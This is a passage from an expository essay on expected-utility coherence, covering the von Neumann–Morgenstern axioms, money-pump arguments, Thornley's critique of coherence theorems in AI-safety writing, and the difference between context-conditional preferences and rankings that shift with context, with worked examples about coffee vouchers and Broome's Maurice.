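# Context-dependent preferences and expected-utility coherence

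## What expected-utility coherence requires

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Economists build models on the theory, and philosophers still debate whether rational agents must follow it.

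A context-dependent preference is a preference between two things that changes with the situation in which the agent holds it or in which the things occur. Most people have many such preferences. Someone might want coffee at eight in the morning but pay to avoid it at eleven at night, or joke with friends but hate to joke at a funeral. On one view, these preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory and expose the agent to sure losses. On another, they are consistent once the description of each option includes the situation. Which view is right depends on what the theory requires and on what happens to an agent that violates it, and writers on the subject often confuse the two.

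### Preferences, prospects and utilities

An agent has a preference when she ranks one thing above another, as when a diner choosing a pizza slice takes onion over pineapple. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. "An onion slice" is therefore shorthand for a fuller description, which also covers how much money the diner has left and, if she minds, whether the slice is hot. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the staff muddle orders, so that asking for onion gives her an 80 per cent chance of onion and a 20 per cent chance of mushroom, her order is a prospect. A slice she can already see on the plate is also a prospect, with one outcome of probability 1. Gustafsson (2022) gives these definitions in *Money-Pump Arguments* before trying to show, axiom by axiom, that a rational agent must obey expected utility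 theory.

Utility is the number attached to an outcome. Suppose onion has utility 1, mushroom 0 and pineapple 0.7. If she orders onion, the muddled staff bring onion 80 per cent of the time and mushroom otherwise. The expected utility of ordering onion is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which beats the 0.7 of a certain pineapple slice, so she orders onion. If the staff got onion orders right only 60 per cent of the time, the expected utility would be 0.6 and she would take the pineapple. The 0.7 need not measure pleasure, only that she is indifferent between pineapple for sure and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of onion and a 30 per cent chance of mushroom.

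### The four axioms and the theorem

X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, and X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent, so X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold. The prospect pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects: for all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. An agent who has to choose between two options may still be unable to compare them. Suppose a woman has no strict preference between a job near her family and a job abroad. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to either salary makes her prefer that job. If she still has no strict preference after the extra dollar, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

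Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. A diner who likes onion at least as much as pineapple, and pineapple at least as much as mushroom, must then like onion at least as much as mushroom.

Continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. However good X is and however bad Z is, a gamble between them must be preferred to Y if the chance of X is high enough, and Y must be preferred to the gamble if that chance is low enough. Gustafsson gives the example of a person who violates continuity because they prefer two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra bar.

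Independence is the axiom people most often break. It requires that if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides must not change the preference. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because they dread ending up with nothing. Many of the same people prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they may get nothing either way. Together these preferences violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into both sides.

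In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that ties the axioms to the numbers. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all X and Y

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X and the sums run over all outcomes. A result of this type is a representation theorem: a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. In von Neumann and Morgenstern the probabilities are objective chances, like those of a fair coin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, other theorists, among them Leonard Savage, read them as the agent's own degrees of belief.

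The theorem's second clause concerns how much freedom remains in choosing u. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes the function as "unique up to a positive affine transformation", which means u can be replaced only by a·u + b, with a above zero. Because probabilities sum to 1, the new expected utility of any prospect is a times the old one plus b, so the order of prospects stays the same. With a = 10 and b = 5, the diner's numbers become 15, 12 and 5, and she makes the same choices. Squaring the original numbers instead gives 1, 0.49 and 0. Onion still comes first and mushroom last, but the 60 per cent gamble on onion (0.6) now beats pineapple (0.49), which reverses her original preference. The zero point and unit of u are therefore arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but her preferences fix the ratios between utility differences.

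Expected-utility coherence doesn't require the agent to think in numbers. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between. An observer can equally well describe him as valuing a life at $510,000 or $590,000, even if he has never thought of a price.

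### The money pump

The diner's preferences could instead be circular, as in Yudkowsky's example, where she prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because onion's number would have to be higher than itself. She might not care whether numbers can represent her preferences, but the money pump argument is meant to give her a reason to.

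A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with less money and something it could have kept for free. For example, a customer about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then accepts free switches to onion and back to mushroom. She ends up with her original mushroom slice and one penny less. The money-pump story goes back to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean collects three $20 bribes from a professor who cannot settle between rank and salary, and the professor ends up with the contract he was first offered.

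An agent that pays to go in a circle takes a dominated course, meaning one that is worse than another available course by every ranking the agent has. An agent can also take a dominated course when it has no settled exchange rate between two goods. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, whatever she thinks an orange is worth.

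The diner loses her penny only if her preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last. If she stopped liking onion partway through, her preferences would no longer form a cycle and the counterman could not take her penny. Critics have objected that an agent is free to revise its preferences. Gustafsson agrees that doing so need not be irrational, but he thinks this is beside the point, because an agent that can escape the loss only by giving up its cyclic preferences has conceded that those preferences were the problem.

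Money also has to matter to her separately from pizza, and she has to prefer pineapple minus some small sum to mushroom. Gustafsson defends this by saying that anyone who really prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. If a person doesn't care about pennies, losing one isn't a sign of irrationality, and the pump would have to take something else that she does care about.

She also has to accept each trade as it comes, comparing only the two slices in front of her. This condition is the main weakness of the classic version. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards that once she holds onion she will swap it for mushroom, so agreeing to onion means ending with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she turns down the onion and keeps the pineapple, having spent a penny on something she wanted without being exploited.

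Gustafsson accepts this and so rebuilds the pump for an agent with foresight. She holds the mushroom slice, and the counterman offers to leave her alone with it if she pays him a penny now. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for onion, and if she refuses that too, for pineapple. If she refuses everything, she keeps the mushroom for free. She again reasons backward from the last offer. She would swap mushroom for pineapple, so refusing the onion would leave her with pineapple. She prefers onion to pineapple, so she would accept the onion. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with onion, and she would rather have mushroom with a penny less, so her foresight leads her to pay for a slice she already has.

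Because the payment ends the sequence, the argument also doesn't need to assume that she would still expect herself to choose rationally after making an irrational move. Some earlier attempts to repair the argument failed because they relied on that assumption. Gustafsson adds that if her preferences stay the same under small uniform changes in her wealth, a longer chain of offers can take more than a million dollars from her. He accepts that she did nothing wrong by paying, since it was her best move at that moment, and places the fault in the preferences that made it so.

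Even a successful money-pump argument doesn't establish which topping to prefer. Yudkowsky counts at least six consistent orderings of three toppings, and an agent with any of them would not lose a penny to the pump.

### A theorem about descriptions, an argument about losses

Under the 1944 theorem, an agent's preferences obey the axioms exactly when they match a ranking by expected utility. An agent that violates independence therefore has preferences that no such ranking can match. The theorem involves no trades or losses, so the claim that the agent will also be worse off needs a separate argument. The two claims are easy to confuse. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives computer-checked proofs of the theorem, introduces transitivity as the axiom that rules out cycles and the money pumps they would lead to, and so presents the motive for the axiom alongside the mathematics.

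In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an argument common among writers on AI safety. According to this argument, theorems show that any agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated courses, capable AI systems will avoid such courses, and so capable AI systems will be describable as expected-utility maximisers. Thornley argues that none of the theorems cited for the first claim proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not deal with losses. The Dutch book arguments concern sure losses from sets of bets, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, which are also the subject of Cox's theorem. The complete class theorem, from statistics, connects dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley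 traces the error to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro that did not address completeness. When a critic accused him of attacking an extreme position that nobody held, he replied that he was attacking only the weak claim that every agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility chooses a dominated course in at least one situation.

Several readers thought the dispute was about words. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay wrote "Of course the VNM theorem IS a coherence theorem", since it shows that actors with four intuitive properties can be represented as utility maximisers. A critic on LessWrong saw no point in what he called the semantic argument, and compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley answered that he had defined his term in the second sentence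 and taken the definition from the people he was criticising.

The critics have a fair case for calling the theorem a coherence theorem. But the label does not add a result about losses, and the critics who used it did not show that the theorem contains one. Some of them also defended the substantive claim about losses, which for Thornley means defending completeness.

A theorem connecting cyclic preferences to losses is easy to prove. Let m(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to move from x to y, negative if someone would have to pay it. Suppose that no round trip ever costs the agent money. Then if it would pay to go from x to y and from y to z, it must demand money to go from z back to x, since otherwise the whole trip would cost it money. The proof is this short because the notation already builds in strong assumptions. Writing m(x, y) assumes that the agent has a price for every pair,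 which is completeness or something close to it, and that the price is the same on every occasion, which means its ranking never changes.

### Which axioms have a pump

For the other violations, one has to argue axiom by axiom, as Gustafsson does. He claims compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost" one for continuity. The argument for completeness assumes none of the other axioms, the one for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all three. But the money pump against a plain cycle like the diner's works without assuming completeness.

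Much therefore depends on completeness, and its money pump is the weakest of the three. The woman with the two job offers holds the one near her family. She doesn't prefer it to the job abroad, and she swaps. The gap in her preferences also lets her swap the job abroad for the first job at a slightly lower salary, which leaves her with her original job and less pay. But her preferences don't require either swap, and an exploiter might get her to make only the first. Gustafsson needs extra principles to show that she is required to swap, chiefly that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still ahead, not on ones the agent has already turned down. Thornley rejects that principle for artificial agents and proposes a rule by which an agent with gaps avoids such losses.

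The money-pump argument for independence is stronger. The person from earlier prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose he holds the one-in-three chance as a two-stage gamble: he has a two-thirds chance of staying in the game, and if he does, a coin toss decides whether he wins $3 million. Before the first stage, someone offers to lock in his gamble for a small fee. If he refuses and stays in the game, the same person will offer him $1 million in place of the coin toss, and he knows he would take it. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less than his current gamble, even after the fee. So he pays to keep himself from switching later, though he could have kept the same gamble for free by refusing both offers.

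That money pump works only against outright reversals, where someone prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture containing Y to the one containing X. The theorem needs a stronger axiom, which also forbids preferring X to Y while being indifferent between the two mixtures. To derive that axiom, Gustafsson has to add completeness, transitivity and the principle that worsening one possible result worsens the whole prospect.

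The money pump against agents who violate continuity does not impose a sure loss. Someone who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar would pay some fixed fee to remove a tiny chance of death from a prospect of two bars, and would pay the same fee whether that chance was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect the fee while giving almost nothing in return, but the agent still gets a slightly lower risk of death. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would not make such payments, though he allows that this is perhaps less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept free. He also notes that a rule that compares prospects from their worst outcomes upwards violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and that no pump can force a sure loss on an agent that follows it. It is hard to call someone foolish for paying a little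 to remove a small chance of dying, and continuity is the safest of the four axioms for an agent to break.

In all of these set-ups, the agent's ranking stays the same from the first offer to the last. Gustafsson stipulates this, and it is built into the notation of the theorem about round trips. The coffee drinker's ranking changes. She may satisfy all four axioms at eight in the morning and again at eleven at night, but with her preference between coffee and no coffee reversed. What do the axioms and the money pumps require of someone whose preferences vary with context?

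## Preferences conditional on context, and rankings that change with it

The coffee drinker wants coffee at eight in the morning and would pay to avoid it at eleven at night. This could describe either Ann or Beth. Ann thinks, at both hours, that coffee is good in the morning and bad late at night. Beth changes her mind about the same cup. At eight in the morning she wants a coffee ordered for noon the next day, and at eleven at night she would pay to cancel the order. Only Beth can lose money this way, because her preference about the same cup changes during the day.

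### One ranking or several

Ann has a conditional preference: one fixed ranking of pairs, each pair consisting of a context and a result. Write (c, x) for getting result x in context c. Ann's ranking includes

(morning, coffee) ≻ (morning, no coffee)

(night, no coffee) ≻ (night, coffee)

and she gives the same ranking whenever anyone asks. The two lines compare four different pairs, so they don't contradict each other, any more than wanting an umbrella in the rain contradicts leaving it at home on a dry day. Nothing here stops Ann from satisfying all four axioms.

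Beth has a shifting ranking. Instead of one relation ≿ she has a family of them, ≿_A, ≿_B and so on, one for each context she may be in, and all of them rank the same futures. A future, here, is an outcome whose description includes when each thing happens and in what context. Beth's ranking shifts because there are two futures f and g such that

f ≻_A g but g ≻_B f.

For her, f is having coffee at noon tomorrow, g is having none, A is the morning and B is the night.

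The word "context" has two meanings in these definitions. In the pair (c, x), c is the context in which the result x happens, while the A in ≿_A is the context the agent is in when it does the ranking. So (c, x) ≿_A (c, y) means that the agent, while in A, likes getting x in c at least as much as getting y in c. A conditional preference depends on c but not on A, while a shifting ranking also depends on A. A man who thinks, both at six o'clock and at midnight, that he shouldn't drive home after five drinks has a conditional preference about driving. If he hands over his car keys at six and demands them back at midnight, his ranking of the same drive home has shifted.

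To find out which kind of preference an agent has, we can describe two futures in full and ask the agent to rank them in each context. If the answers always agree, the preference is conditional, and if they differ, the ranking changes with context. The question has to concern the same event each time. "Do you want coffee now?" fails this requirement because "now" refers to a different cup at eight and at eleven, so Ann would answer yes and then no without changing her mind. A better question is "Do you want coffee at noon tomorrow, at your desk, after a normal night's sleep?" Ann, whose preference is conditional, gives the same answer at both hours, while Beth, whose ranking changes, gives different answers.

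An agent's purchases are a poorer guide to whether its preferences are conditional on context or its ranking changes with context. Ann and Beth both buy a coffee at eight and turn one down at eleven, and their behaviour differs only when someone offers them a drink for later.

New information can also make the answers differ. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a short book on how decision theory can handle changing preferences, describes someone who has to pick one of two lottery tickets. She doesn't care which she gets until she learns that the left-hand ticket has won, and then she strongly prefers that one. Throughout, she prefers holding a winning ticket to holding a losing one. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a derived change, because the new preference follows from an old one plus a fact. A fundamental change alters a preference that doesn't rest on any other. The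 test screens out derived changes as long as it asks about full outcomes, such as holding the winning ticket, and not about "the left-hand ticket".

Cases in which news changes the person are harder to classify. In another of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, an outgoing woman learns by letter that someone she loved has died, and she loses her taste for company. They count the change as fundamental because her dislike of parties doesn't follow from anything in the letter. Under the test, the classification depends on what she would have said a year earlier if asked how she would want to spend an evening in the month after such a death. If she would have said "at home", her ranking already covered her present context and hasn't changed. If she would have said "with friends" but now says "at home" about that same evening, her ranking has changed.

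### Whether rankings really shift

Some economists have doubted that fundamental preferences ever change. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that everyone has the same stable tastes and that apparent changes have other explanations. On their account, a heroin addict has a constant taste for a commodity they call euphoria, which heroin helps to produce. The more euphoria he has consumed, the more it costs him to produce. His demand for euphoria responds little to its price, so he takes more heroin as the price rises. They treat fashion similarly. By the same reasoning, someone who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and wouldn't wear them now wanted social distinction both times, and only the means of getting it changed.

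The fashion story is plausible, and the test supports it. If asked in 1985 whether she would want shoulder pads at a party where everyone else had long since given them up, the wearer might well say no, which would express a conditional preference. The addiction story is much weaker. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that heroin interferes with the nervous system, where preferences are stored, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. They expect growing up and pregnancy to change fundamental preferences too. Stigler and Becker's model also achieves its simplicity by adding assumptions, such as an unobserved commodity and a demand for it that hardly responds to price.

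Franz Dietrich and Christian List make a more general objection, which the book endorses. A theorist can recast any change of taste as new information by distinguishing the alternatives finely enough, but the agent then needs beliefs and preferences about far more alternatives than any real person seems to have in mind. This argument favors a model in which tastes change, but it doesn't prove that the stable-taste model is false. Still, by midnight the man with the car keys doesn't seem to have learned a new fact about driving.

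### Champagne on a birthday

In a large class of cases, the context is the date. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan for spending a stock of goods over time will still want to follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. In his example, a person may give extra weight to the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. If only the birthday matters, his preference is conditional, and the champagne has the same weight in March as on 25 September. But if the weight grows as the date approaches, he may rank the same bottle differently against other pleasures in March and in September.

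In his model, a person at date τ judges a plan of consumption C by

Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt.

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t. It depends on t directly, which is how the formula accounts for birthdays. The discount weight λ depends only on how far t is from the present, and it is the only part of the formula that changes as time passes.

Strotz proved that the person will always confirm her earlier plans only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which means discounting every future period at the same rate. The weight of a later date relative to an earlier one is then k raised to the number of days between them, whatever today's date is. With any other function, this ratio depends on today's date. Suppose she must choose between 10 units of satisfaction on day 5 and 16 units on day 6, and the weight of something d days away is 1/(1 + d). On day 0 the smaller reward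 is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the larger 16/7, or about 2.3, so she plans to wait. On day 5 the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger 8, so she takes the smaller one. With weights of 0.7^d, the larger reward is worth 1.12 times the smaller on both days, so she keeps to her plan.

Reversals of this kind are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* cites experiments in which people and other animals prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, but switch to the smaller one when it is near. It also describes a person who always intends to save for retirement but always prefers to indulge one last time first. It treats such reversals separately from cyclic preferences, which can cause trouble even when the preferences never change.

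### The voucher

The person who fails to save ends up with a different life from the one she planned, but nobody has taken her money without giving her something in return. Whether someone could do so depends on which trades are available to her.

Suppose an agent holds a voucher for coffee at noon. In context A, it would pay up to 3 credits to have tea at noon instead of coffee. In context B, it would pay up to 3 credits to have coffee at noon instead of tea. A vendor will exchange either voucher for the other for 1 credit. At ten o'clock, the agent is in A and pays 1 credit to swap its coffee voucher for a tea voucher. At eleven, it is in B and pays another credit to swap back. At noon it drinks coffee, as it would have done without trading, but it has 2 credits fewer.

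In both A and B, the agent ranks coffee with 2 credits gone below coffee with none gone, so refusing both swaps dominates accepting them. If the contexts that morning had been A, B, A, B, it would have lost 4 credits. The vendor could have charged almost 3 credits a swap and the agent would still have accepted.

Now suppose the vendor serves the drinks at once. In A, someone hands the agent a coffee, and the agent pays 1 credit to swap it for a tea, which it drinks. In B, someone hands the agent a tea, and the agent pays 1 credit to swap it for a coffee, which it drinks. The agent has again paid 2 credits, but this time each swap got it a drink worth 3 credits more to it than the one it gave up, so it has lost nothing.

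Let f₀ be the future an agent gets by refusing every offer. If the agent has a single transitive ranking, the same in every context, its trades can't leave it with f₀ minus some money. Its first trade takes it to f₁, which it prefers to f₀, its second takes it to f₂, which it prefers to f₁, and so on. By transitivity it prefers the last future to f₀, but it likes f₀ with less money less than f₀ itself. The voucher holder can end up with f₀ minus some money because its ranking changes with the context. In A it prefers f₁ (tea, 1 credit gone) to f₀, and in B it prefers f₂ (coffee, 2 credits gone) to f₁. Neither ranking contains both preferences, so transitivity doesn't imply that it prefers f₂ to f₀.

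The vendor also needs a persisting good, meaning something the agent acquires in one context and still holds, uses or feels in another. The voucher is one, because the agent buys it in A and can still exchange it in B. A drink finished in A is not, because the agent can't exchange it in B even if it regrets the choice. The agent's trades in A then affect only what it drinks in A, and since its ranking within A is consistent, those trades can't return it to where it began with less money. The same holds for its trades in B.

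Credits persist too, and an agent can do badly through them alone. Suppose that in A it pays 5 credits for a better lunch, which it values at 6 in A and at nothing in B. In B it sells its afternoon rest, which it valued at 10 in A but values at 3 in B, for 4 credits. It ends with the better lunch, no rest and 1 credit fewer. By A's ranking that is 5 credits worse than making neither trade (6 − 10 − 1), and by B's ranking 4 credits worse (0 − 3 − 1). The agent's course is therefore dominated, though it isn't strictly a money pump, since the agent doesn't end up with what it started with. It too depends on a shifting ranking and on something that carries over from A to B.

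An agent whose ranking is consistent within each context can fall into a money pump only if its ranking changes between contexts and the good it trades carries over from one context to the next. Two options, such as coffee and tea, are then enough for a pump. The classic cycle needs at least three, because no fixed ranking can put coffee strictly above tea and tea strictly above coffee.

### Shirts for weekends and weekdays

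Paying repeatedly to exchange a durable good is not a money pump if the person's ranking of what to have on each day stays fixed. Suppose someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, owns one shirt, and pays a dollar every Saturday and every Monday to exchange it. After a week he has the red shirt he started with and 2 dollars less, but he has also had the two days in green that he paid for. His ranking is stable, because he gives the same answer on Wednesday and on Saturday when asked which colour he wants to wear next Monday. He should buy a second shirt if it costs less than the 104 dollars a year he spends on exchanges, but failing to do so wouldn't make his preferences incoherent.

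His conditional preferences don't protect him from exploitation if they are inconsistent within one context. Suppose that for next Monday he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green, and that he holds a ticket for a red shirt on that day. He trades it for a yellow ticket, trades the yellow ticket for a green one, and then pays a dollar to exchange the green ticket for a red one. He now has his original ticket and a dollar less, even though his ranking never changed and every trade concerned the same day. An agent with conditional preferences therefore has to be consistent within each context, even though it may want opposite things in different contexts.

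### Ignoring, foreseeing and planning

The voucher holder lost its 2 credits because at ten o'clock it did not consider what it would do at eleven. Gustafsson distinguishes two ways of making this mistake. A myopic chooser considers each trade separately, like the diner in the classic money pump. A naive chooser picks the best available plan and takes its first step, without asking whether it will stick to the plan later. In this case both make the same trades. At ten, the naive chooser prefers the plan of swapping to tea and keeping it, so it swaps. At eleven, of the remaining plans it prefers going back to coffee, so it swaps again. Strotz calls a person who never notices this pattern a spendthrift.

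A chooser with foresight works backwards, as the diner did once she knew all the offers. At ten it reasons that if it takes the tea voucher, it will pay to get rid of the voucher at eleven and end up with coffee at noon, 2 credits poorer. So it refuses the swap and has its coffee without paying anything. Strotz calls this consistent planning, in which the agent looks for the best plan among those it will actually follow. Economists usually call it sophisticated choice, and Peter Hammond's 1976 work on changing tastes is a standard reference for the contrast with naive choice.

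Foresight also makes the agent willing to pay to restrict its later choices. Suppose that at ten o'clock the vendor offers a lock, which for 1 extra credit makes the tea voucher impossible to exchange. The foreseeing agent buys the swap and the lock together. It gets tea for 2 credits, which it ranks in A as 1 credit better than coffee with nothing spent, so it would have paid up to 2 credits for the lock. Strotz thought people often do this. They join Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest, and he had his own nine-month salary spread over twelve months even though he lost interest by doing so. He saw nothing irrational in this, and he thought people don't do it more because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and want to keep their options open.

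The voucher gives a rough measure of that reluctance. Let p be the chance that B arrives before noon, and suppose the agent in A maximises expected value by its ranking in A. An unlocked swap leaves it 2 credits better off than coffee if B doesn't arrive and 2 credits worse off if B does, for an average gain of 2 − 4p credits. It therefore takes the unlocked swap whenever p is below one half, and it will pay at most 4p credits for a lock. If p is 0.1, that limit is 0.4 credits.

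A shifting ranking can be harmless at some prices and expensive at others. If the vendor charged 4 credits for a swap, none of the choosers would trade in either context, and the agent's change of mind about tea would cost it nothing. The economics paper *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* uses the term "effectively consistent" for plans that an agent with changing tastes has no reason to revise, and suggests that such plans reduce its exposure to sure losses.

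A third chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. According to Piper's summary in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014), the agent resolves when it chooses to abide by its choice, and later abides by it because of that resolve. At ten the plan-keeper decides to swap to tea and keep it. At eleven it would like to swap back, but it doesn't. It has tea at noon, having spent 1 credit and avoided paying for the lock.

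The table compares the four courses. Each credit is worth 1, and in each context the less-liked drink is worth 0 and the better-liked drink is worth 3.

| Course | Who takes it | At noon | Value by A's ranking | Value by B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | Foreseeing chooser, no lock on sale | Coffee, nothing spent | 0 | 3 |
| Swap in A, keep the tea | Plan-keeper | Tea, 1 spent | 2 | −1 |
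| Swap in A, swap back in B | Naive chooser | Coffee, 2 spent | −2 | 1 |
| Swap in A with a lock | Foreseeing chooser, lock on sale | Tea, 2 spent | 1 | −2 |

Two of these courses are dominated. The naive chooser ends up with the same coffee as an agent that refused every swap, but with 2 fewer credits. The foreseeing chooser that bought a lock ends up with the same tea as the plan-keeper, but with 1 fewer credit. Refusing every swap isn't dominated, and neither is swapping to tea and keeping it, because the agent would rather have the tea in A and would rather have kept the coffee in B. Calling either of these a loss means favoring one context's ranking over the other's.

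The foreseeing chooser does even worse if it starts the morning with a tea voucher, which is what it wants in A. It knows that at eleven it will pay a credit to switch to coffee, so when the vendor offers at ten to lock the voucher for 1 credit, it pays. Like the diner who paid to keep her mushroom slice, it ends up with what it already had and 1 credit fewer. Foresight exposes an agent with a shifting ranking to this money pump, although it protects the agent from some others.

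### Why keep a plan made in another context?

The plan-keeper avoids both dominated courses, but at eleven o'clock it has to turn down a trade that would leave it 2 credits better off by its current ranking. Gustafsson rejects plan-keeping as a way out of money pumps because, on his principle, only the options still ahead count. Piper objects that requiring agents to choose afresh on each occasion brings back the myopia Strotz criticised, and adds that an agent that can't remember its past and plan accordingly can't choose rationally at all.

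Piper's point has more force when the ranking stays the same than when it shifts. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by then you have no reason to drink, and knowing this, you may be unable to form the intention. Someone who reliably keeps her plans can form it. She gets the million and a day of illness, and by the ranking she has when she drinks, she is still far better off than if she had never made the plan.

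The voucher holder can't say this at eleven o'clock. It now ranks tea with 1 credit gone below the coffee it would have had without a plan. It is following a plan based on a ranking it no longer holds, and if it had passed through B before A, it would have planned to keep the coffee. So the order in which it happened to meet the contexts determines which context's ranking it follows.

Frederick Schick's remedy, in Piper's summary, is for the agent to look back over its choices, notice that they contradict each other, and stop. If a voucher holder notices at eleven that it is about to buy back the coffee it paid to get rid of, it will keep the tea. If it notices only after the second swap, it will keep the coffee and lose no more than 2 credits. Looking back limits the loss but doesn't determine which drink the agent should stop at. Piper thinks that Schick's remedy implicitly relies on resolve,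 since noticing a contradiction changes nothing unless the agent can bind itself to stop.

### One agent or several

It is harder to say whether a dominated result shows that the voucher holder is irrational than it was for the diner with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson argued in a 2013 article that the case against cyclic preferences doesn't need a series of trades. The dean could offer all three contracts at once, and the professor would have to take one while preferring another. Piper replied that a single choice reveals only which contract the professor likes best, so a cycle can show up only over time. That reply assumes that preferences show only in what people choose. Strohmaier and Messerli, who think that preferences are mental states that cause choices, would have no reason to accept it.

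The dispute makes no difference when an agent's ranking changes with context. If offered coffee and tea, the agent takes tea in context A and coffee in context B. It never has to choose against its current preferences, and its ranking at each moment satisfies every axiom. The conflict appears only when it trades in one context and then in the other.

Strotz concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". In his view, a man can rationally abandon yesterday's best plan because his ranking is different today, and he is irrational only if he ignores that he will do the same again tomorrow. Strotz compares such a man to a family of brothers who share the proceeds of an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the money and then dies, and the next brother takes over with his own favourites. The current head can rationally set up an irrevocable trust, or spend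 heavily on the brothers he likes while he can, however much money the family wastes.

The comparison explains how each of the voucher holder's choices can be reasonable even though together they waste credits. But the brothers can waste money without any of them regretting it, if the loss falls on those who come later, whereas the voucher holder has a single stock of credits and cares about them in both A and B. After the round trip, it would have been better off refusing by its preferences in either context, so in both it has a reason to want the trading to stop. This is a weaker criticism than calling the holder irrational, but it applies whether A and B count as one agent or two.

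Stopping the trade means deciding which ranking to act on, and Strotz had only a practical suggestion for that decision. He would trust a person today to divide her money between 1960 and 1970, and would let her bind herself to the division, as long as the arrangement began a couple of years off. He worried about choices that weigh a nearby pleasure against later costs. His advice suits a person whose ranking shifts because a reward is near. It gives no reason to trust the voucher holder's ranking at ten o'clock over its ranking at eleven, because the voucher holder wants tea in A and coffee in B for reasons unrelated to how close noon is.

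## Counting the context as part of the outcome

Ann likes coffee in the morning but not at night. Her preferences are consistent because she ranks pairs of a context and a result. If we recorded only the results, she would seem to prefer coffee to no coffee and also no coffee to coffee. Splitting "coffee" into "coffee in the morning" and "coffee at night" removes the contradiction. This is an example of redescription, which philosophers often call reindividuation. It splits one outcome into several by adding a feature, such as the context, so that an apparent inconsistency disappears. Hardly anyone objects to it in Ann's case, but it can make almost any set of choices look consistent, and philosophers disagree about its limits.

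### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses a man called Maurice, who had first appeared in his book *Weighing Goods* two years earlier. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if he has to choose between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks that staying home would be cowardly. With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are

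H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice's preferences form a cycle, like the diner's preferences among pizza slices, but he has a sensible reason for each one. He considers it cultured to choose Rome over the mountains, so he worries about cowardice only when he would be turning down the mountains to stay home.

Now split "home" in two. Let H_R be staying home when the alternative is Rome, and H_M staying home when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences become

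H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M.

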